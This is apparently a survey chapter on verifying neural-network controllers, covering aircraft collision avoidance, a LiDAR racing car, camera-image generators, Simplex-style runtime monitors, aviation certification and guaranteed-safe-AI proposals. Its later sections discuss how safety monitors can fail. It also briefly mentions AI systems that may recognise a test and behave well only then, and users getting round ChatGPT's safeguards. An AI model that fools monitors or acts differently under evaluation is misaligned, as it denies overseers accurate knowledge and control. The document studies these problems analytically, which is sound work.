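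Simulation can also test the complete system, including parts that a proof about a network omits. After Julian and colleagues improved their training data, the networks' advisories matched the table well, but simulations still showed too many reversals. This happened because the training method had widened the gap between the best score and the others, so the system's online costs, which adjust the scores, often no longer changed the choice. When the group retrained the networks to account for the online costs, the probability of a reversal fell from 0.0435 to 0.0314, compared with 0.0270 for the table.

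Researchers can also check each approach against the other. In their probabilistic analysis of VerticalCAS, Katz and colleagues compared the proved upper limits with the results of 1,000 simulations from each starting point they tested. Both methods identified the same dangerous regions, and the limits were only slightly higher than the simulated probabilities, so they were not excessively cautious. The proof also covered starting points that nobody had simulated. But both methods used the same model of how pilots and aircraft behave, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is right. Engineers need flight data to check that. An ASTM guide advises that several flight tests may be necessary to validate the simulation models before anyone uses them to calculate a risk ratio.

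## How verified controllers behaved on real machines

A closed-loop proof implies that a controller never fails under the modelled conditions. To find out how well that guarantee holds outside the model, engineers have to run the controller on real hardware and count the failures. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues did this with a one-tenth-scale racing car.

### The racing car and its proof

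The car drives through hallways joined by right-angled turns. It uses LiDAR to measure its distance from the walls with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 rays covering 270 degrees. A neural network takes some of these readings ten times a second and outputs a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle stays constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

The environment model has to describe both the car's motion and its sensor. For the motion, Ivanov and colleagues used a standard model of a car with front steering, simplified so that the car always moves in the direction it points. The sensor model is plain geometry. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, then

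reading = d / cos φ

Rays that run nearly parallel to a wall make this formula hard to analyze. If the wall is one metre away, one degree of uncertainty about the car's heading changes the reading by about 6 centimetres for a ray 60 degrees from the perpendicular to the wall, and by about 27 centimetres for a ray at 75 degrees. Near a corner, a ray could hit any of up to four walls depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier has to check each case separately.

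The group trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and TD3, a later variant of DDPG designed to make training more stable. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units.

The property requires the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway, to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. That time is long enough for the car to reach top speed, take one turn and get about halfway along the next hallway.

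Verisig, the tool they used, follows sets of states forwards, and the sets grow too large if they start out wide. The group therefore cut the starting range into 0.5-centimetre slices, and tried 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres if that failed. At 0.2 centimetres, each controller needs 100 analyses. For the two 21-ray controllers that needed this width, each analysis took a little over an hour on average. The network took only about 10% of the time, and the models of the car and its sensor took the rest.

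The number of rays limited which controllers the group could verify. With 21 rays, they verified seven of twelve controllers. They stopped work on four others after ten hours on the thinnest slices, and the remaining one crashed the tool. With 41 rays, less than 4% of a full scan, they nearly completed a proof for one of two controllers, but two of its 100 slices had not finished after 24 hours. With 61 rays, they could not verify either of two controllers.

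### 240 runs in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They tested each of the twelve 21-ray controllers ten times with the hallway unaltered and ten times with most of its reflective surfaces covered. A reflective surface can deflect a ray so that the sensor detects no obstacle in that direction. They counted a seven-second run as safe if the car hit no wall, a weaker requirement than the proved distance of 0.3 metres.

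| Controllers | Number | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, DDPG | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Verified, TD3 | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| **All verified** | 7 | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Unverified, DDPG | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Unverified, TD3 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **All unverified** | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| **All** | 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

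With the surfaces covered, about 10% of runs ended in a crash, and the crashes were spread evenly over the controllers. The verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the unverified ones in 90%, which is evidence against Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that "the verification result is strongly correlated with safe performance". The unverified controllers' good performance is not surprising, because the tool had found no fault in them and had only failed to complete a proof. The runs do support the other conclusion Ivanov and colleagues draw, that the sensor model is fairly accurate when few rays are reflected.

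The six crashes by verified controllers in the covered hallway are harder to reconcile with the proof, which rules out any crash. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes there to LiDAR faults they could not completely eliminate.

In the unmodified hallway, 67% of the verified controllers' runs were safe, compared with 58% for the others. If all runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. Repeated runs with the same controller tend to have the same outcome, so the evidence for a real difference is even weaker.

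The training algorithm made a much larger difference. In the unmodified hallway, the TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Five of the seven verified controllers came from TD3, which explains the verified group's small lead. The two verified DDPG controllers did worse than the unverified ones. One crashed in all ten runs and the other in eight. Ten crashes in ten runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the first controller's rate of safe runs in that hallway is below 26%, despite its proof of safety. Six controllers per algorithm are too few, though, to establish that TD3 is generally safer.

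How hard a controller is to verify may help predict how it behaves on a real machine. All five verified TD3 controllers passed with slices of 0.5 centimetres, while the two verified DDPG controllers needed slices of 0.2 centimetres. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that controllers that need thinner slices are more sensitive to changes in their input, and these two failed badly when rays went missing. However, two DDPG controllers that the tool could not verify at any slice width were each safe in eight of ten runs.

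To check that missing rays caused the crashes, the group randomly removed five rays around the turn in simulation. Two DDPG controllers then stayed safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers in 75% and 83%. In the unmodified hallway, the same four controllers had 0, 4, 9 and 9 safe runs out of ten, respectively. The group reproduced the fault, but neither training algorithm produced a controller robust to it.

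### Adding the faults to the model

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used recordings from these experiments to add the reflections to the environment model. They kept the geometric formula for clean readings and trained a network to predict which rays would fail, given the car's position and the clean scan. The model sets those rays to the maximum range.

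They predicted failures instead of distances because a failed ray jumps from one value to another, whereas a neural network's output changes continuously. A network that generated the distances directly would also produce all the values in between, so the verifier would have to consider readings that never occur.

They simulated four of the 2019 controllers with this fault model and compared the results with the real runs:

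| Controller | Verified in 2019 | Safe in simulation | Safe in the real hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer | No | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units per layer | Yes | 92% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer | Yes | 98% | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer | No | 29% | 0 of 10 |

Waite and colleagues describe all four controllers as already verified, but two of them did not pass verification in 2019. The fault model identifies the dangerous controller, which the original sensor model could not do, but its predicted safe rates are too high for all four. The differences for the first three are small enough to be chance. The fourth crashed in all ten runs, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its true safe rate were the predicted 29%.

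This comparison favors the model, because Waite and colleagues had only 115 recordings and used all of them for training. A closer fit to the recordings did not always improve the predictions. Their largest network fully matched every training scan, yet it predicted that 74% of runs would be safe for the controller that was safe in nine out of ten real runs.

They then added a denoiser, a network meant to restore the clean readings before they reach the controller. With the fault model and denoiser in place, they verified that one of the TD3 controllers takes the turn safely from the same 20-centimetre starting range. The proof needed 8,236 slices, which took three hours each on average, or nearly three years of computing time on a single processor. They left tests on the real car for future work, so nobody yet knows whether this proof predicts the car's behaviour better than the 2019 proofs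 did.

### An image generator in place of the camera

A known hallway provides a formula for clean LiDAR readings. No such formula exists for a camera, because the picture also depends on light, weather, surface markings and whatever else is in view. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images. (Sydney Katz, the first author, also led the probabilistic analysis of VerticalCAS.)

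The example is a Cessna 208B taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. Software reduces each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A network then estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and the aircraft steers in proportion to both. With two or three inputs, a verifier could divide the input space into cells, but 128 pixel values are too many for that. No one can write down which combinations of those values look like a runway, either.

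The image generator is one of two networks in a generative adversarial network (GAN). It is trained against the other, the discriminator, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading error, plus two latent variables, which are numbers representing everything else that can differ between two pictures taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Katz and colleagues trained the GAN on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They then trained a simpler generator to imitate the first one, because their verification tool required a plain ReLU network.

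Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, two for the state and two latent variables. For any small range of states, a verifier can then find the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could output over all values of the latent variables. The group divided the states into 16,384 cells and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from each one.

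They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. They also proved that from any position on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

Both results hold for every image the generator can produce, even if the latent variables change arbitrarily from one step to the next. Both assume the camera never delivers an image outside that set, but glare on a wet runway could easily produce one. All the training images came from a simulator and from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the group left other weather and times of day for future work.

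The group also narrowed the set of images after early verification results showed that the generator often produced faulty ones near the ends of the latent variables' range. They cut that range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. Excluding images that don't look like a runway is reasonable, but it also weakens the theorem, which then covers fewer images.

To measure how well the generator covers the training data, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image it can produce to each training image. The distances were mostly small, and the cut to ±0.8 did not increase them much. But they were rarely zero, so even most of the training images lie slightly outside the set that the proof covers. As a next step, the group proposed a proof that also allows for small changes to every pixel, which could close that gap. They tested the controller on simulator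 images but not with a real camera.

### Better proofs and better images

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) made the taxiing analysis more precise. The earlier method rounded the reachable set up to whole cells after every step, and the rounding errors accumulated. The new method combined two steps of generator, controller and aircraft motion into one large network and rounded only after both. The final region near the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240.

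They also analysed a harder problem, in which a car must use camera images to brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. They divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. When they rounded after every step, they couldn't prove any cell safe, even those where the car was far away and almost stationary. At 20 decisions per second, the car barely moves in one step, but rounding always allows it to reach the next cell, so after enough steps the analysis includes a collision. By combining three steps, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulation found failures in another 3,463, and 3,868 remained undecided.

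When the controller made ten decisions per second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, but the controller performed slightly worse. A controller that is easier to verify is therefore not always safer. Cai and colleagues also state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) finished the proof for the same generator and controller. They worked both forwards from the starting states and backwards from the collisions. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of the failures probably have little to do with the controller. The car in their model can brake at no more than 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per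 second. By a rough calculation, no controller could prevent a collision in nearly a third of all the cells.

The proof is now complete, but the generated images are poor. Their structural similarity to simulator images that the generator had not seen is only 0.449, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues found that the generated images match the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure. We may therefore learn little about a car with a camera from a complete proof about such images.

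The group therefore also built a better generator, whose latent variables represent physical quantities such as lighting. The assumption behind a proof is then easier to understand, because it is a range of lighting conditions instead of a range of arbitrary numbers. For colour images, the new generator scores 0.823, compared with 0.489 for an earlier one with 130 times as many parameters. Using the new generator, the group has so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 are still unanalyzed.

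For this result, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the network that estimates distance from the image, because the original uses attention, which verifiers can bound only loosely. In ten hours of computing, they could verify 120 cells with the replacement but only 10 with the original, though the original is more than twice as accurate. The new generator was trained only on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

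### Putting a number on the gap

Another approach leaves the images out of the proof. It treats a perception network's output as the true value plus an error, and the proof has to hold for every error up to a limit derived from data.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method called conformal prediction. If engineers have recorded 99 errors, a new error from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so there is at least a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. The method doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution of errors.

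A closed-loop proof requires the limit to hold at every step of a run. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For a seven-second run with 70 steps and 95% confidence overall, the limit may fail at each step with a probability of about 0.07%. That requires at least 1,399 recorded runs, and Waite and colleagues had 115 recordings of the racing car. Even with 1,399 runs, the limit at each step would be the largest error recorded there.

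Geng and colleagues get tighter limits by dividing the states into regions and calculating a limit for each. LiDAR may be accurate in a straight hallway but unreliable at a certain angle to a reflective surface, so a single limit for all states would be too loose almost everywhere. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill. The later paper adds a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, steered by a conventional controller. For both cars, the reachable sets were much smaller than with limits that depend on time.

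*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a component that either detects something or misses it. For each group of states, it estimates a range that should contain the true probability of detection. With 100 groups, each range needs 99.95% confidence to give 95% confidence that all of them are right. If they are all right, the resulting model never makes the system look safer than it is.

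These guarantees depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones. Limits measured in the covered hallway would have been valid there but useless in the unmodified hallway. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) notes that simulation-based testing has the same weakness.

The motion model can be wrong too. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator that includes random effects. They look for a function γ that satisfies

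| average next state in the simulator − next state in the model | ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state x and command u. They run the simulator 1,000 times from each point on a grid and add a margin for sampling error and another for the states between grid points. They then design a controller that works in the simple model even if each step is off by as much as γ.

A controller based on Sangeerth and colleagues' earlier method, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs of a small wheeled robot. Their new one had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The theorem is weaker than this result suggests, because it guarantees with about 96% probability that the average path is safe, and individual runs can still hit an obstacle. The limit on position error is also very loose, at about 0.11 per step, when the robot can move at most 0.01. The researchers have so far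 used the method only to measure the gap between a model and a simulator, and they plan to use data from real machines later.

### A small verified module on a real robot

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) returned to real hardware, using a robot whose main controller is far too large to verify. They split the software into a large model and a small network. The large model interprets the instruction and, in most versions, camera images, and summarises them in a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, combines these numbers with distance readings from 11 LiDAR rays and chooses the action. The safety rules refer only to the distance readings, for example by forbidding the robot to drive forward when an obstacle is close. The proof must show that the small network obeys these rules for every possible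 list of numbers, so a mistake by the large model cannot invalidate it.

For the real robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 2, the verifier certified the network on 77.1% of the possible inputs. On the rest, a runtime monitor, which Corsi and colleagues call a shield, checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

The certificate is statistical. It gives 97.6% confidence that the robot breaks the rules on at most 0.5% of the possible inputs in the certified region. A robot that often encounters those inputs could break the rules more than 0.5% of the time.

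The robot made 18 real runs with the shield and 18 without it, and completed its task in 11 (61.1%) of each. It had no collisions with the shield, but collided in five runs (27.8%) without it. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time, so the shield probably helped. However, 18 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence.

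The robot achieved these results without retraining after simulation, and its LiDAR rules carried over to hardware better than its ability to find the goal. But Corsi and colleagues assume that the safety sensors are properly calibrated, and they did not test the kind of fault that made the racing car crash. If a reflective surface made a nearby obstacle look distant, the small network and the shield would receive the same wrong reading, and the shield could let the robot drive into the obstacle.

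## Safety monitors and certification in aviation

The shield on Corsi and colleagues' robot covered the cases their proof did not. Engineers can go further by adding a simpler component that can overrule the learned controller, then verifying only that component and proving nothing about the controller itself. This approach, called run-time assurance, also works for controllers that are not neural networks. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

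### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a general form of this idea. It combines an unverified controller, a verified backup controller and a monitor that chooses between them. In one common version, each control cycle runs as follows:

1. The sensors send the current state to both controllers and the monitor.
2. The unverified controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor predicts where that action would take the machine by the next cycle, and checks whether the backup could still keep it safe from there.
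4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes control.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the backup starting from that state keeps all future states recoverable. A car moving at full speed towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

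Designers must prove that the backup keeps the machine inside the recoverable set, R. They must also prove that whenever the monitor lets the unverified controller act, the machine stays admissible until the next check and is still in R at that check. If the machine starts in R, it therefore stays safe in every cycle, whichever controller is in charge. The proof doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works, so that controller can be a network of any size.

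Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second under a learned controller and must stop before a line. The backup controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that checks only once a second must switch to the backup earlier than that, because the learned controller could accelerate before the next check. If it accelerated at 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft would cover 10.5 metres and reach 11 metres per second by the next check, and would then need another 30.25 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore safely leave the learned controller in charge only if the line is at least 40.75 metres away. With ten checks a second, that distance falls to about 26.5 metres.

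For more complicated machines, no simple formula describes R, so designers approximate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups the methods into formulas derived in advance, proofs computed on demand and fixed sets of safe states. All of them trade computing time against caution, and a very cautious monitor switches to the backup unnecessarily. Lal, McKinnis and colleagues address this trade-off for an aircraft that switches between a neural network and a classical controller. They try to keep the network in control for as long as possible while ensuring that the aircraft can always recover within a fixed time.

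The backup itself may be too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. The general idea, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes, is to compute the backup's future path while the machine is running and keep the latest path that passed the check. If a new path fails, the machine follows the stored one. A bad plan from the backup then does no harm, as long as the model that predicts the paths is right. Mehmood and colleagues proved their architecture safe and applied it to neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft. It prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

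### How a guard can fail

The taxiing calculation assumes a certain braking force. If a wet surface halved that force, the aircraft would need 60.5 metres to stop from 11 metres per second. If the monitor switched to the backup 30.25 metres before the line, exactly as its model required, the aircraft would overrun the line by 30.25 metres.

The sensors are another weak point, as with the robot's shield. According to *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers in the usual layout receive the same sensor data. If a sensor reports that the line is 20 metres further away than it is, the monitor will switch to the backup 20 metres too late, and the backup may not brake hard enough. Protecting against such faults requires an independent measurement.

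*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and backup run correctly in every control cycle. The original Simplex design protects against faults in the complex controller, but not against a failure of the computer that runs the controller, monitor and backup.

Some situations have no safe backup. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. In Bak and Tran's encounter between a slow ownship and a fast intruder, for example, the ownship may already have been outside the recoverable set when the intruder came into range, in which case no monitor could have helped.

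### Falling back on the lookup table

The ACAS Xu networks are meant to imitate an existing table, so the table is an obvious backup. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a hybrid that uses a network wherever a verifier can show that it agrees with the table, and uses stored table data everywhere else.

They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are points in the table. For each box, the verifier checks that

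advisories the network can give in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives for the box

If the check fails or remains undecided, the designers store the box and its table entries in a "safety net". In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current state. If that box is in the safety net, the system uses the table entries. Otherwise, it runs the network.

The monitor's decisions are therefore fixed before the flight, and it doesn't need to predict the aircraft's motion. But unlike Simplex, it guarantees only that the network's advisories agree with the table, not that the aircraft can always avoid a collision. Where the table's advisories differ within a box, the monitor accepts any of them, so if one corner calls for a strong left turn and another for a strong right, the network may give either. The table gave a single advisory in 87% of the boxes.

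Damour and colleagues checked only one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, with τ at zero, which left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast approximate verifier took about a quarter of an hour for each of three network designs, and exact solvers then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it had left undecided. Checking every combination of speeds would involve 121 times as many boxes and take roughly eight to ten months at the same rate. The group justified the restriction by saying that these speeds are the worst case "most of the time". That is a weak basis for a guarantee, especially since Bak and Tran later found that many collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder.

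Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built public versions for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They used a simpler check, which runs each network at every point in the table and stores all the points where it is wrong:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
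| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every point. It would do so even with a very bad network, which would only need more stored corrections and therefore more memory. For VerticalCAS, corrections to about 2% of the points take up over 99% of the memory, though Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

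The guarantee does not cover the states between those points. The system rounds each state to the nearest point, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate between scores. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced over the full circle, rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that puts the intruder almost 800 feet to the side of its true position, which is more than the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the states in between, but checking them takes far more computation.

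A system that only needs the best advisory may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues' binary decision diagrams take up about 12 megabytes in total, compared with 4.7 gigabytes for the tables. On one small embedded computer, a diagram returned an advisory in 7 microseconds on average, while a network took 514. But because the diagrams lack scores, they cannot handle several intruders at once. The networks in Christensen and colleagues' final design have a similar limitation, because the group trained them to pick the table's best advisory rather than to reproduce its scores.

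All these designs treat the table as correct. Boniol and colleagues tested it against the ten properties from the Reluplex study, and four failed for at least one previous advisory. They concluded that properties proved on the networks can be false for the table, but the four failures support this less strongly than they appear to. Properties 1 and 2 concern the score for clear of conflict, so diagrams without scores cannot test them as originally written. Properties 5 and 7 failed only after turn advisories. The Reluplex study had posed them for networks that run after clear of conflict, and the table passed both in that case. Still, Boniol and colleagues raise a fair question about whether the table or the properties should define correct behaviour, because any unsafe advice in the table would also be in a fallback that uses it.

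### What aviation authorities ask for

In conventional aircraft software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement. They cannot do this for the weights of a neural network, so authorities are developing additional rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance in several stages. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new issue of the guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

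Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. The evidence includes requirements, suitable training data, verification, robustness tests and monitoring in service. The agency also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a realistic role, training and a way to override the system.

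EASA's W-shaped development process extends the traditional V-shaped one, which runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing. The W adds steps for managing data, training the model and verifying the result. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) shows a further verification step after engineers implement the model on its final platform. This step matters because a proof about the trained network doesn't automatically apply to a version converted for aircraft hardware.

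SAE International and EUROCAE are still jointly writing the main industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

As of the 2025 draft, the first edition will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers, and that do not change in service. The ACAS Xu networks fit that description because they learned from the table's scores, but the racing car's controllers do not, because they were trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

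The draft also limits how critical the component can be. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The first edition covers nothing more critical than level C. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong advisory from ACAS X could be catastrophic, so a network that issued advisories without a guard would probably fall outside the standard. Adding a guard could bring the network within the standard, because aviation practice can allow a lower level for a component if an independent component protects against its failures. The guard itself would then have to meet the higher level.

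The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance on certifying AI. It has supported research on Overarching Properties, an approach in which the applicant argues from stated premises that a system is safe, instead of following a fixed list of development steps. The method is still under development for machine learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

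### Where formal proof fits

EASA sets objectives but does not prescribe methods for meeting them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools or methods to use. Formal proof is therefore one way to meet some of the objectives, but an applicant still needs other evidence for the rest.

It can be particularly useful for EASA's objective LM-04, which calls for a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that limits from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking every point in the table, which leaves no unseen inputs on the grid. The same check helps meet the objectives that require applicants to verify the trained model, and later the implemented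 one, against its requirements.

This works because the table, unlike the ten Reluplex properties, is a complete specification. Damour and colleagues consider those properties insufficient for certification and note that they have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard. Their own certification argument has 120 elements, including claims, reasoning and evidence, and the proof of agreement with the table supports only part of it. They also compare the hybrid with the original table in simulation, because agreement with the standard's data may not be enough to show that the whole system behaves properly.

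Every such argument depends on the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can define it as a range for each input. A broader definition would also include weather, time of day and pilot reaction time. Christensen and colleagues treat these definitions as equivalent for their purposes and use the input ranges, but checking every point in those ranges doesn't test whether rain blinds a sensor or a pilot responds late.

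The ranges can also be narrow. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that similar grid steps over the full range would give about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 for each HorizontalCAS network. A complete check of the smaller domain does not cover an encounter at 400 knots, so operators also need a way to detect when an aircraft leaves the domain. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect changes in data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

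## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI and the objections to them

Aviation authorities certify components that have a fixed job and a defined operating domain. Some AI researchers want comparable guarantees for far more capable systems in much less predictable surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general framework for such guarantees. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who co-developed Reluplex.

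Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in AI systems. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Proponents point to bridge engineering as a better model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade, though it did not prove that any particular bridge would stand.

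### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, like the environment model in a closed-loop proof. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then issues a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation.

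The verifier acts as a gatekeeper, so an action or plan proposed by the AI goes ahead only if the verifier approves it. As in a Simplex architecture, nobody has to verify the AI's own network. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a runtime monitor that compares observations with the world model and hands control to a backup if the two disagree.

They rank the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

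| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Random tests generated from templates |
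| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input in unlimited time |
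| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound limit on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Reluplex reaches level 9 if rounding errors are ignored, and its ten properties are level 3 specifications. The head-on property concerns only the network's output, so it holds in every possible world, which on a literal reading is level 5 for the world model. But a network can satisfy this property without preventing any of the collisions in the cases it covers, so a high level is of little use if the specification leaves out the outcome people care about.

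Dalrymple and colleagues also seem to rank hand-written world models too high, expecting them to reach level 4 or 5. Engineers wrote the racing car's hallway model by hand, but the model left out the reflections that made the car crash.

### Proof as the only path

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further and argues that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under its plan, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary code with a machine-checkable proof that the code meets its specification. The powerful systems in use would therefore generally not be neural networks. Secure hardware would run only code with such a proof, and DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would likewise operate only with a proof of safety.

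The plan relies on proofs being easy to check, even though they can be very hard to find. A complete proof checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. People could therefore accept a proof without trusting the AI that produced it.

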